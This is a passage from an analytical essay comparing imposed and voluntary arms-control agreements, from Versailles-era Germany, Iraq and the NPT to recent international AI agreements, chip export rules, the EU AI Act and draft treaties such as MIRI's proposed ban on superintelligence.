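In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres and its nuclear weapons programme. Iraq accepted within days, but the resolution was binding regardless. UN inspectors directed much of the destruction themselves, whereas Allied inspectors in Germany had watched German authorities destroy their own weapons.

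International inspectors in Iraq eliminated more than 38,000 chemical munitions, along with missiles, production equipment and nuclear facilities. Iraq secretly destroyed many other weapons in 1991 and kept poor records, so it could not later prove they were gone. Until 1995, it also denied having made biological weapons. It revealed much more that August, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

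Iraq's cooperation with the inspectors collapsed in 1998. They left that December, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. American-led investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had no stockpiles when the war began, although Saddam had hoped to restart some programmes once sanctions ended.

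Iraq had therefore largely obeyed the ban on weapons while breaking its duty to cooperate. In 1927 the Allies had certified Germany's compliance even though they knew it was cheating, and in 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons it no longer had. Outsiders who force a limit on a hostile government may find it very hard to tell whether the limit is working.

The sanctions also gave Iraq little reason to cooperate. The resolution promised to lift the ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq disarmed, but American officials repeatedly suggested that sanctions would stay while Saddam was in power. A penalty deters cheating only if a state can avoid it by complying. In the earlier model, a reluctant state needed an expected penalty of at least 1 to keep an agreement. Suppose the penalty is 2, and the state has a 90% chance of being punished if it cheats and a 60% chance if it complies.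 Cheating then raises its expected penalty by only (0.9 − 0.6) × 2 = 0.6, so the state cheats even though its enforcer punishes almost every violation.

Syria's disarmament was a similar mix of success and evasion. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that it used chemical weapons and did not comply with inspections, and that other members suspended some of its rights as a result. In both countries, pressure removed most of a dangerous stockpile but did not produce a government that inspectors could trust.

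### Warships and missile defences

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 to avoid an expensive battleship race. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan had wanted a better ratio, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew it would settle for this one. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japan bargained from a weak position, but no one forced it to sign.

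The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors, but it needed them less than most arms treaties do because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. The five powers scrapped or cancelled dozens of large ships, then competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A cap on the computing power used to train AI models could similarly push developers to compete on better algorithms or data.

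A further treaty in 1930 limited cruisers too, and angered much of the Japanese navy. Later that year a nationalist shot the prime minister who had supported it. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, and military leaders gained more influence over Japan's governments. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington treaty at the earliest permitted date, and the treaty expired for all five members at the end of 1936. Japan's later leaders gave little weight to the consent their predecessors had given in 1922, which is consistent with the Bonn experiment on inherited rules.

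In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers the Washington treaty relatively successful. Partly for that reason, he would leave a withdrawal clause out of an AI treaty if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. The Washington treaty's long minimum term may have kept Japan from leaving. But Japan's governments mostly supported the treaty in the 1920s, so the treaty's first decade is weak evidence that the lack of an exit kept it in force.

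The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Each side feared it would have to build many more missiles if the other could shoot them down. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites, which they cut to one in 1974. Each side used satellites to check that the other was complying.

In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty, which was voluntary and had no outside enforcer, survived this serious breach, although improving relations between the two countries probably helped more than the treaty itself did.

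The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left six months later. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. Russia objected but was too weak to threaten a costly arms race. Its main formal response was to abandon START II, a nuclear arms treaty that had never entered into force. In the theoretical example, two willing states kept their agreement because each feared the arms race that would follow if it cheated, but by 2001 the United States had much less reason to fear such a race.

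When relations between states worsen, a negotiated limit can also stay in place without the means to check it. New START limited American and Russian nuclear forces. Russia stopped allowing inspections under the treaty and suspended its participation in 2023. Both countries said they would still respect the numerical limits, but Wasil and colleagues noted that compliance had become harder to confirm. The treaty expired in February 2026.

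The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has 189 members and none has ever withdrawn, which makes it look even more durable than the ABM Treaty, but a government has little reason to leave a treaty if it can cheat without being caught. The convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a biological weapons programme as a member until defectors exposed it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

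The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has members that joined in almost every way a state can join an agreement. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they can get help with civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Most members joined willingly, though the technical help was an inducement for some.

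AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) puts the number of parties to the treaty at 191. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. This record is impressive, but most members had neither the means nor a strong wish to build a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel had both, and they never joined.

South Korea and Taiwan are better tests of pressure. South Korea was secretly working towards a bomb when it ratified the treaty in 1975. The United States warned it that continuing would endanger their whole relationship, and pressed France to cancel the sale of a plant for extracting plutonium. Taiwan had joined early but kept up secret research. The United States forced it to stop some of this work in the 1970s, and to close its main research reactor in 1988 after one of its senior nuclear scientists revealed the programme to the CIA.

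Neither has built a bomb since. Both depended on American protection or weapons, so the United States could punish them by withdrawing its support. This fits Leeds and Savun's finding that weak states seldom break alliances with strong ones. Surveys in the 2020s regularly found that most South Koreans favoured having their own nuclear weapons, so the country's restraint does not show that its people have come to want the limit.

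The United States had no such hold over North Korea, which joined the treaty in 1985 while seeking Soviet reactors. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave, then suspended its withdrawal just before it took effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Many members still do not accept that it left lawfully, as Finke notes, but this has not limited its arsenal.

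Iran is still a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2002 an opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work, and UN sanctions followed. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted tighter limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States, which was supposed to provide some of that relief, left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. According to Wasil and colleagues, Iran kept complying at first, then complied less and less as the sanctions tightened.

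Force may have set Iran's nuclear programme back, but outsiders now know less about it. In June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging all three uranium enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since, and its stock of highly enriched uranium is unaccounted for (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. Since then the IAEA has inspected only the Bushehr power plant, according to *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (Israel National News).

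In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council. Iran, Russia and China replied in November that inspections could fully resume only after attacks and threats had ended. That month Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described a growing debate in Tehran about leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported on 23 November that parliament already had exit bills before it and was ready to pass them quickly if the country's leaders decided to leave.

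In May 2026, the NPT's members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on the sentence. Iran objected to it and to the removal of wording that condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president called the third failure "disastrous for this regime".

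That may be too pessimistic. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and says that review conferences should not focus on such issues. But *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) finds divisions beyond Iran, in disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The treaty's obligations do not depend on a successful conference, though experts cited in *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) said that it continues with less legitimacy. Iran's decision will probably matter more than the missing document.

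Across these cases, insiders and political opponents exposed much of the cheating. German Social Democrats leaked details of the work in the Soviet Union, and defectors or dissidents revealed secrets in Iraq, Taiwan, Iran and the Soviet biological programme. Satellites worked well for detecting a huge radar, but they cannot show what scientists are doing inside a laboratory. Protecting whistleblowers could therefore be important to an AI treaty, whether states joined it freely or not.

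### Imposed limits that lasted

Finland fought alongside Germany in the Second World War, and its 1947 peace treaty limited it to 41,900 military personnel and 60 military aircraft and banned missiles and submarines. The Finnish chapter of the UNIDIR collection describes how these terms lasted more than four decades without a change to the text. Finland read the personnel limit as covering only those serving at any one time, and trained more than a million reservists. Britain disagreed with this reading but did not press the matter, because the Soviet Union showed no interest in it.

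When Finland wanted missiles in the early 1960s, it argued that the ban covered only offensive ones. Britain accepted this in 1962, on condition that Finland bought about as many missiles from Britain as from the Soviet Union. Finland used the same approach to buy modern sea mines in 1983. The limits lasted partly because they were relaxed whenever Finland badly needed them to be. An AI treaty relaxed in this way might survive for decades without preventing anything dangerous.

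West Germany accepted its arms limits partly as a trade. By the early 1950s the Western allies wanted German soldiers to help defend Western Europe against the Soviet Union, but France feared a rearmed Germany. In October 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. In 1955 the allies gave up most of their occupation powers and admitted West Germany to NATO. On the four-step scale, the promise lies between induced and pressured, because West Germany gained a great deal but was still under occupation when Adenauer made the promise.

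Versailles had singled out Germany for inspection. The new arms control agency also checked the stocks of its other members on the European mainland, although only West Germany had renounced these weapons. Some limits on West Germany's conventional arms could change if West Germany requested it, NATO's commander recommended it and two thirds of the members agreed. One weakness was that France never ratified the agreement that would have guaranteed the agency access to private firms.

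West German leaders did not fully accept the nuclear limit at first. In 1957 and 1958 they secretly explored nuclear cooperation with France and Italy, until Charles de Gaulle ended the project. But West Germany ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, and in 1990 it again renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, this time on behalf of a united Germany.

The American occupiers of Japan soon regretted the arms limit they had imposed. Article 9 renounces war and bars Japan from ever maintaining armed forces. After the Korean War began in 1950, the occupation authorities ordered Japan to create an armed police reserve of 75,000 men, which became the Self-Defense Forces in 1954. Vice President Richard Nixon said in Tokyo in 1953 that disarming Japan had been a mistake.

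Japanese voters, opposition parties and courts made governments justify each new military activity under Article 9. No foreign inspectors enforced it, and the 1951 peace treaty with Japan contained no arms limits. Governments argued that the article allowed forces for self-defence, and in 2014 the cabinet decided that those forces could also help defend an ally in some circumstances. The text has not changed in more than 75 years, but Japan now has one of the world's stronger militaries. Article 9 therefore suggests that an imposed rule can win domestic support, but it is weaker evidence that such a rule can keep its original strength.

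### What Versailles lacked

Continued enforcement is part of the difference. Allied inspectors left Germany in 1927, while American troops stayed in West Germany and Japan for decades, mainly to protect their hosts. France and Britain would have had to risk a war to punish Germany in the 1930s, but the United States could have threatened to withdraw its troops from West Germany or Japan, as it did with South Korea. A threat to stop helping a state is usually easier to carry out than a threat to invade it, so it is more credible.

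West Germany and Japan also gained more under their limits than Germany had after the First World War. West Germany got its sovereignty, allies and a large conventional army. Japan got protection and could spend less on defence. Interwar Germany did not join the League of Nations until 1926, and the general disarmament it had been led to expect never happened.

Domestic support was the third difference. Almost no German party defended the Versailles limits the way the Japanese left defended Article 9. Support in West Germany grew more slowly, and may have resulted partly from the security and prosperity that came with the limits.

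These advantages occurred together, along with total defeat, new democratic governments and a common enemy, so we cannot tell from these cases which mattered most. Iraq's case suggests that enforcement alone is not enough to make a limit last, since Iraq faced inspections, sanctions and air strikes but could not count on a reward for complying. Finland's case suggests that a limit can last without much enforcement or enthusiasm if the state can adapt it.

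The Finnish limits also survived because both enforcers remained content with them. Italy signed a similar treaty in 1947, but the Western powers soon wanted a stronger Italian army and let Italy rearm. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria broke their limits because the Soviet Union was preparing for a possible war with Yugoslavia. In all four countries, the enforcers had stopped wanting the limits. A coalition that imposed AI limits on a state might likewise drop them if it later wanted that state's help against a more dangerous rival.

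## The record of AI agreements so far

Nobody has yet forced a state to limit its AI, and almost all existing AI agreements are voluntary texts with no legal force. The oldest agreement in the table below is three years old. These texts can show how voluntary commitments erode when governments or commercial incentives change, but not whether imposed ones would have lasted longer.

| Arrangement | Members | Place on the scale | Legal force | Main strain so far |
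|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Voluntary | None | New governments in Washington and London |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Voluntary | None | Competition between developers |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | 20 states and the EU have signed | Voluntary | Binding once in force, which it is not | Slow ratification |
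| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Voluntary | None | New American government |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States or Britain | Voluntary | None | Two leading AI states refused to sign |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Voluntary | No treaty | New American chip restrictions |
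| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six states and ten companies at its launch | Voluntary | None | Too new |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 | United States and nine partners | Voluntary, perhaps partly induced | No treaty | Too new |

The change of American government in January 2025 strained most of the earlier arrangements at the same time. Much of the erosion may therefore have a single cause, so these eight cases are not independent tests.

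### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, by accident or through misuse. They promised to study the risks together and keep meeting, but they did not commit to any limits. Downs and colleagues would call such an agreement shallow, because a state can comply by doing what it would have done anyway.

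The Bletchley Declaration has no exit procedure, so a state that loses interest doesn't have to withdraw and can just refuse to sign the next text. At the Paris summit of February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain, which had both changed government since Bletchley, did not sign.

The British government complained that the Paris statement lacked practical detail and did too little about national security, so its refusal to sign is weak evidence that Britain had become less concerned about dangerous AI. The American refusal is stronger evidence of reduced concern. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation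 could kill the AI industry.

Both countries endorsed the declaration of the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration dealt mainly with economic development and access to AI. This resembles the choice in Barrett's models between a treaty with many members and one that requires a lot of them.

### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia made more specific promises than governments had. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out the level at which it would consider risks intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. Four more companies joined later.

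Publishing a framework was the easiest of these promises to keep and is the easiest to check. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies that had published one, all among the 20 signatories, so eight signatories had not kept the promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks during 2025. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft for the Paris summit, then missed its own deadline for finishing it.

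There is more detailed evidence on an earlier set of pledges, which companies made to the Biden White House from 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping eight commitments. The average score was a little over 50%, and the best company, OpenAI, scored 83%. On protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

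The scores measure disclosure more directly than compliance. A company with good but secret security would score zero, so a zero does not prove that a company left its models unprotected. Disclosure still matters, because a rival cannot be reassured by precautions it cannot see.

Competition has put pressure on these commitments. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report for it. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, while the company said it was keeping them. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its leaders argued that a promise by one company made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

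In Krasner's terms, the companies' commitments resembled a convention, in which each party behaves well whatever the others do. Some companies then turned theirs into something closer to a contract, in which each party's behavior depends on the others'. The Seoul commitments contained no penalty for this, and the companies could change their own frameworks without asking the governments that had hosted the summit. An agreement between states could at least require the members to approve such changes, but states would have the same reasons to want them.

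### The institutes that changed their names

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes to test advanced models around the time of the Bletchley summit. The two institutes and their counterparts from seven other countries and the EU first met as an international network in San Francisco in November 2024.

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and focused its work on threats such as cyberattacks, crime and biological weapons. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests models, but the government also told it to guard against foreign regulation that would burden American companies. Later that year the network dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

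The network continued while the purposes of some of its institutes shifted, so a count of members would not show this change. The new names do not prove that safety work has weakened. The institutes' technical staff may be useful to governments with different views on regulation, much as NATO's joint command proved useful for new tasks after the Cold War.

The institutes were still in demand in November 2026. Governments and companies that signed the Paris Call planned to build on the network's work evaluating advanced models, including for the risk of losing control of them, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of Britain's institute (Libnanews, 2026).

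### A treaty waiting for ratifications

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first legally binding international treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. States that join must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty does not cap the power of AI models, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, so it would do little to restrain a race between military rivals.

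The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union, which is not a member, ratified on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. It was still the only party in September, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis. The treaty therefore still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from members. It takes effect only three months after these requirements are met, so it was almost certainly not in force at the start of December 2026.

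Signatures have come in faster. The Council of Europe's June 2026 list names 19 states and the EU as signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also lists Albania, which signed on 15 June.

Portfolio describes the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation for this gap. A government that signs gains a reputation for supporting human rights in AI without yet having to change its laws. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote and new legislation. It would also create a conference of the parties, which would interpret the treaty and monitor how members apply it but could not punish them. Some governments may be reluctant to start that process.

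A signature still has some legal effect, because Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a signatory from defeating a treaty's object and purpose before deciding whether to ratify it. However, a signature is a poor guide to current policy. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but Trump has declared that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general.

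### A hotline that was not yet working

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would report.

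The channel was still not operating in mid-November, according to the American broadcaster VOA (2026), and the two governments had been relying largely on direct contact between senior officials. They had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set up such a channel, each government would first need its own rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the system. An AI agent that broke into websites in the other country could be one reason for a warning.

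The channel comes close to what Barrett called a coordination problem, since neither government wants to mistake an accident for an attack. This makes it one of the easier kinds of agreement to sustain without an enforcer. But each side could gain by staying silent about an incident that revealed what its models can do. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

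Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's news agency quoted Xi more generally as wanting AI to remain "under human control". Without a shared text, outsiders cannot tell what would count as a violation.

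The idea of human control has survived a change of American president. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under Biden's successor, Bessent described a broader principle covering any major military operation.

The United States tightened its chip restrictions in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. The summit still went ahead, and Bessent said the rivalry over AI would not affect the agreement on military decisions (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* expected China to respond to further restrictions with similar measures. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". If he was right, the arrangement depends heavily on the two leaders, and Trump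 is due to leave office in January 2029.

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows. He thought China was close enough to the United States to believe it could catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Similarly, in Aarne and Petrie's model, a state that expects to win a race has less reason to accept limits.

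### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. Executives of seven AI companies took part, but ten companies signed the resulting declaration. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The six states involved were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain.

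The Élysée's official text of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork. The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, publish non-sensitive results, and improve warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to create ways to shut down their models and to let qualified outsiders test them. Governments promised to give whistleblowers secure channels for reporting risks. Insiders exposed much of the cheating on past arms limits, so these channels could be among the more useful parts of the declaration.

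The French government announced no timetable and no sanctions, and the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration for lacking means of enforcement. Experiments by Tyran and Feld suggest that even a weak penalty can help when people choose it, but the declaration includes no penalty.

The absence of major signatories matters at least as much as the absence of penalties. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent joined the discussion. Britain and Japan also took part without signing. Of the six states that signed, only France, Canada and the Netherlands had signed the Bletchley Declaration, so 25 of the 28 Bletchley countries were not among the first signatories. They may not all have lost interest, since the Paris Call involves greater commitments than the Bletchley Declaration and remains open to new signatories.

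### The San Francisco Declaration

Six days later the United States announced another declaration with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All ten countries belong to Pax Silica, a group the United States launched in December 2025 to secure technology supply chains. According to VOA, they will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect ports, energy supplies and computer networks.

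The San Francisco Declaration is about who controls the technology, and its members did not agree to limit their own models. It could still become the basis of the kind of bloc Gruber described if Pax Silica's members reserved the best chips for each other.

China objected to the declaration. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the group an "exclusive small circle". A bloc built to compete with China would find it harder to bring China into a shared safety agreement later.

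Some members may have hoped signing would give them easier access to American chips, which would make their membership partly induced. But within a day or so, the United States announced new licence requirements for advanced chips going to two members, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

### Access to chips

Those requirements were part of a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Earlier restrictions mainly limited where companies could ship chips, so a Chinese company could still rent American chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule's purpose is to close this gap.

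A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give companies from China, Russia or about 20 other places more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule can also cover chips already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the owner of a foreign data centre must get permission if it later starts using those chips to serve such customers above the limit.

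The rule puts pressure on governments as well as companies. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond by restricting imports from them. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. It may have been responding to American concerns, or to data centres' demands on its electricity grid.

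None of this is an imposed multilateral safety agreement. The United States wrote the rule alone, can change it alone, and accepted no limit on its own AI in return. Other governments have taken on no duties under it. Its stated aim is to protect American national security, and it doesn't stop a company with permitted chips from training a dangerous model. If the United States threatened to cut off a country's chips unless it joined a treaty with safety limits, that treaty would count as pressured.

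The pressure may not last. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, which they may buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it catches up, losing access to American chips will hurt it less, as the model by Broner and colleagues would predict.

American policy can also change before then. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across much of the world. The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the new rule formally cancels it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). CNA reported that Trump has also suggested China might be able to buy Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips within about three years, after newer designs have overtaken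 them.

### Access to the European market

The European Union puts pressure on foreign developers through its market. Under its AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must document them for regulators, follow copyright rules and publish summaries of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks such as large cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies that break the rules can face fines based on their worldwide revenue, according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*.

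The AI Act also applies to developers that refuse voluntary pledges. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, and Meta also declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, but both must follow the Act for models they offer in the EU. A developer may find it cheaper to apply the European rules everywhere than to build a separate version for Europe, in which case the Act would also affect people in countries that never adopted it.

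But the AI Act is not an international agreement with the United States or China. EU institutions made it for the EU market, and it binds companies but not their home governments. A company can avoid most of the Act's duties by keeping a model out of Europe. It could also train a model in the United States and use it internally there, which is a serious gap if the main danger comes from unreleased systems.

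The EU has relaxed its timetable after criticism from companies and the American government. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as some AI used in criminal investigations, by 16 months to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into other products, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2028. The Brussels Times' *EU bans AI-generated sexual deepfakes as high-risk rules face delays* reports the new dates. The delay does not cover the separate duties for general-purpose models, but like the cancelled AI Diffusion Rule, it shows that the side applying pressure can weaken that pressure before anyone has tested whether it works.

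## Draft AI treaties and how they mix consent with force

Researchers have drafted AI agreements far stricter than anything governments have signed. Most drafts rely on the leading AI powers to join willingly and then press other states to follow. The drafts differ on how to treat a member that later wants to leave.

| Design | Who joins willingly | Who is pressed | Who enforces it | How a member leaves |
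|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence (November 2025) | United States and China | Other states, if rewards fail | Any member, with force as a last resort | Twelve months' notice, and it gives up its AI chips |
| Temporary cap on training (July 2026) | NATO members and China | States outside | Nobody, but violators lose reputation | Four months' notice after extraordinary events |
| Conditional treaty (2025) | United States, China and others | States outside, perhaps through trade | Each government, over its own developers | Not specified |
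| Mutual threats of sabotage | Nobody signs anything | Every state with an advanced project | Rival states | It cannot |

### A ban that outlasts membership

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, thinks that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably lead to human extinction. Four of its researchers drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

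The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that many. Anyone with chips more powerful in total than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient chips and training methods.

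The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council. Scher and colleagues thought that neither country was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but that both would agree if their leaders understood the danger. Other countries might join out of the same concern, or for security and access to AI infrastructure. Those that refused could face sanctions. On the four-step scale, the treaty would be voluntary for its two founders and could be voluntary, induced or pressured for everyone else.

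Under the draft treaty, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could act to stop it, whether or not the suspect had signed. Except in emergencies, the member would have to try sanctions and other peaceful means first. It could then sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. MIRI's *Summary* presents the draft as a way to avoid war, because before anyone uses force, it offers states inspections, a procedure for disputes and an orderly way to leave.

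These limits would be imposed on any state that never signed. A treaty cannot create duties for such a state, so the draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Lawyers disagree about how far that right covers a threat that has not yet become an attack. If an unlawful strike forced a state to sign, its signature would be void.

The treaty has no end date. A member could leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, a condition common in arms treaties. Before leaving, it would have to show the other members that it could no longer build dangerous AI, and hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Members could still attack the project if it later tried to build superintelligence, so leaving the treaty would not free a state from the limit.

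However, a state that leaves to build superintelligence has a strong reason to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest stronger barriers for members that want them. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. Chips could require a licence that several states must keep renewing. Members could also put their data centres in other countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

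### Restraining states that never sign

In a separate post, MIRI argued that the ban could work even if some countries stayed out. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips, and TSMC makes almost all of them in Taiwan. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and three South Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory the chips use. If the United States, China and their close allies acted together, they could deny outsiders the chips, the machines and the memory.

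Outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Outsiders could not secretly rent replacements, because members would monitor how their own chips were used and by whom. Members would also ban their citizens and companies from funding, teaching or hosting forbidden research anywhere. Countries that joined would get supervised access to the coalition's computers and help paying for monitoring.

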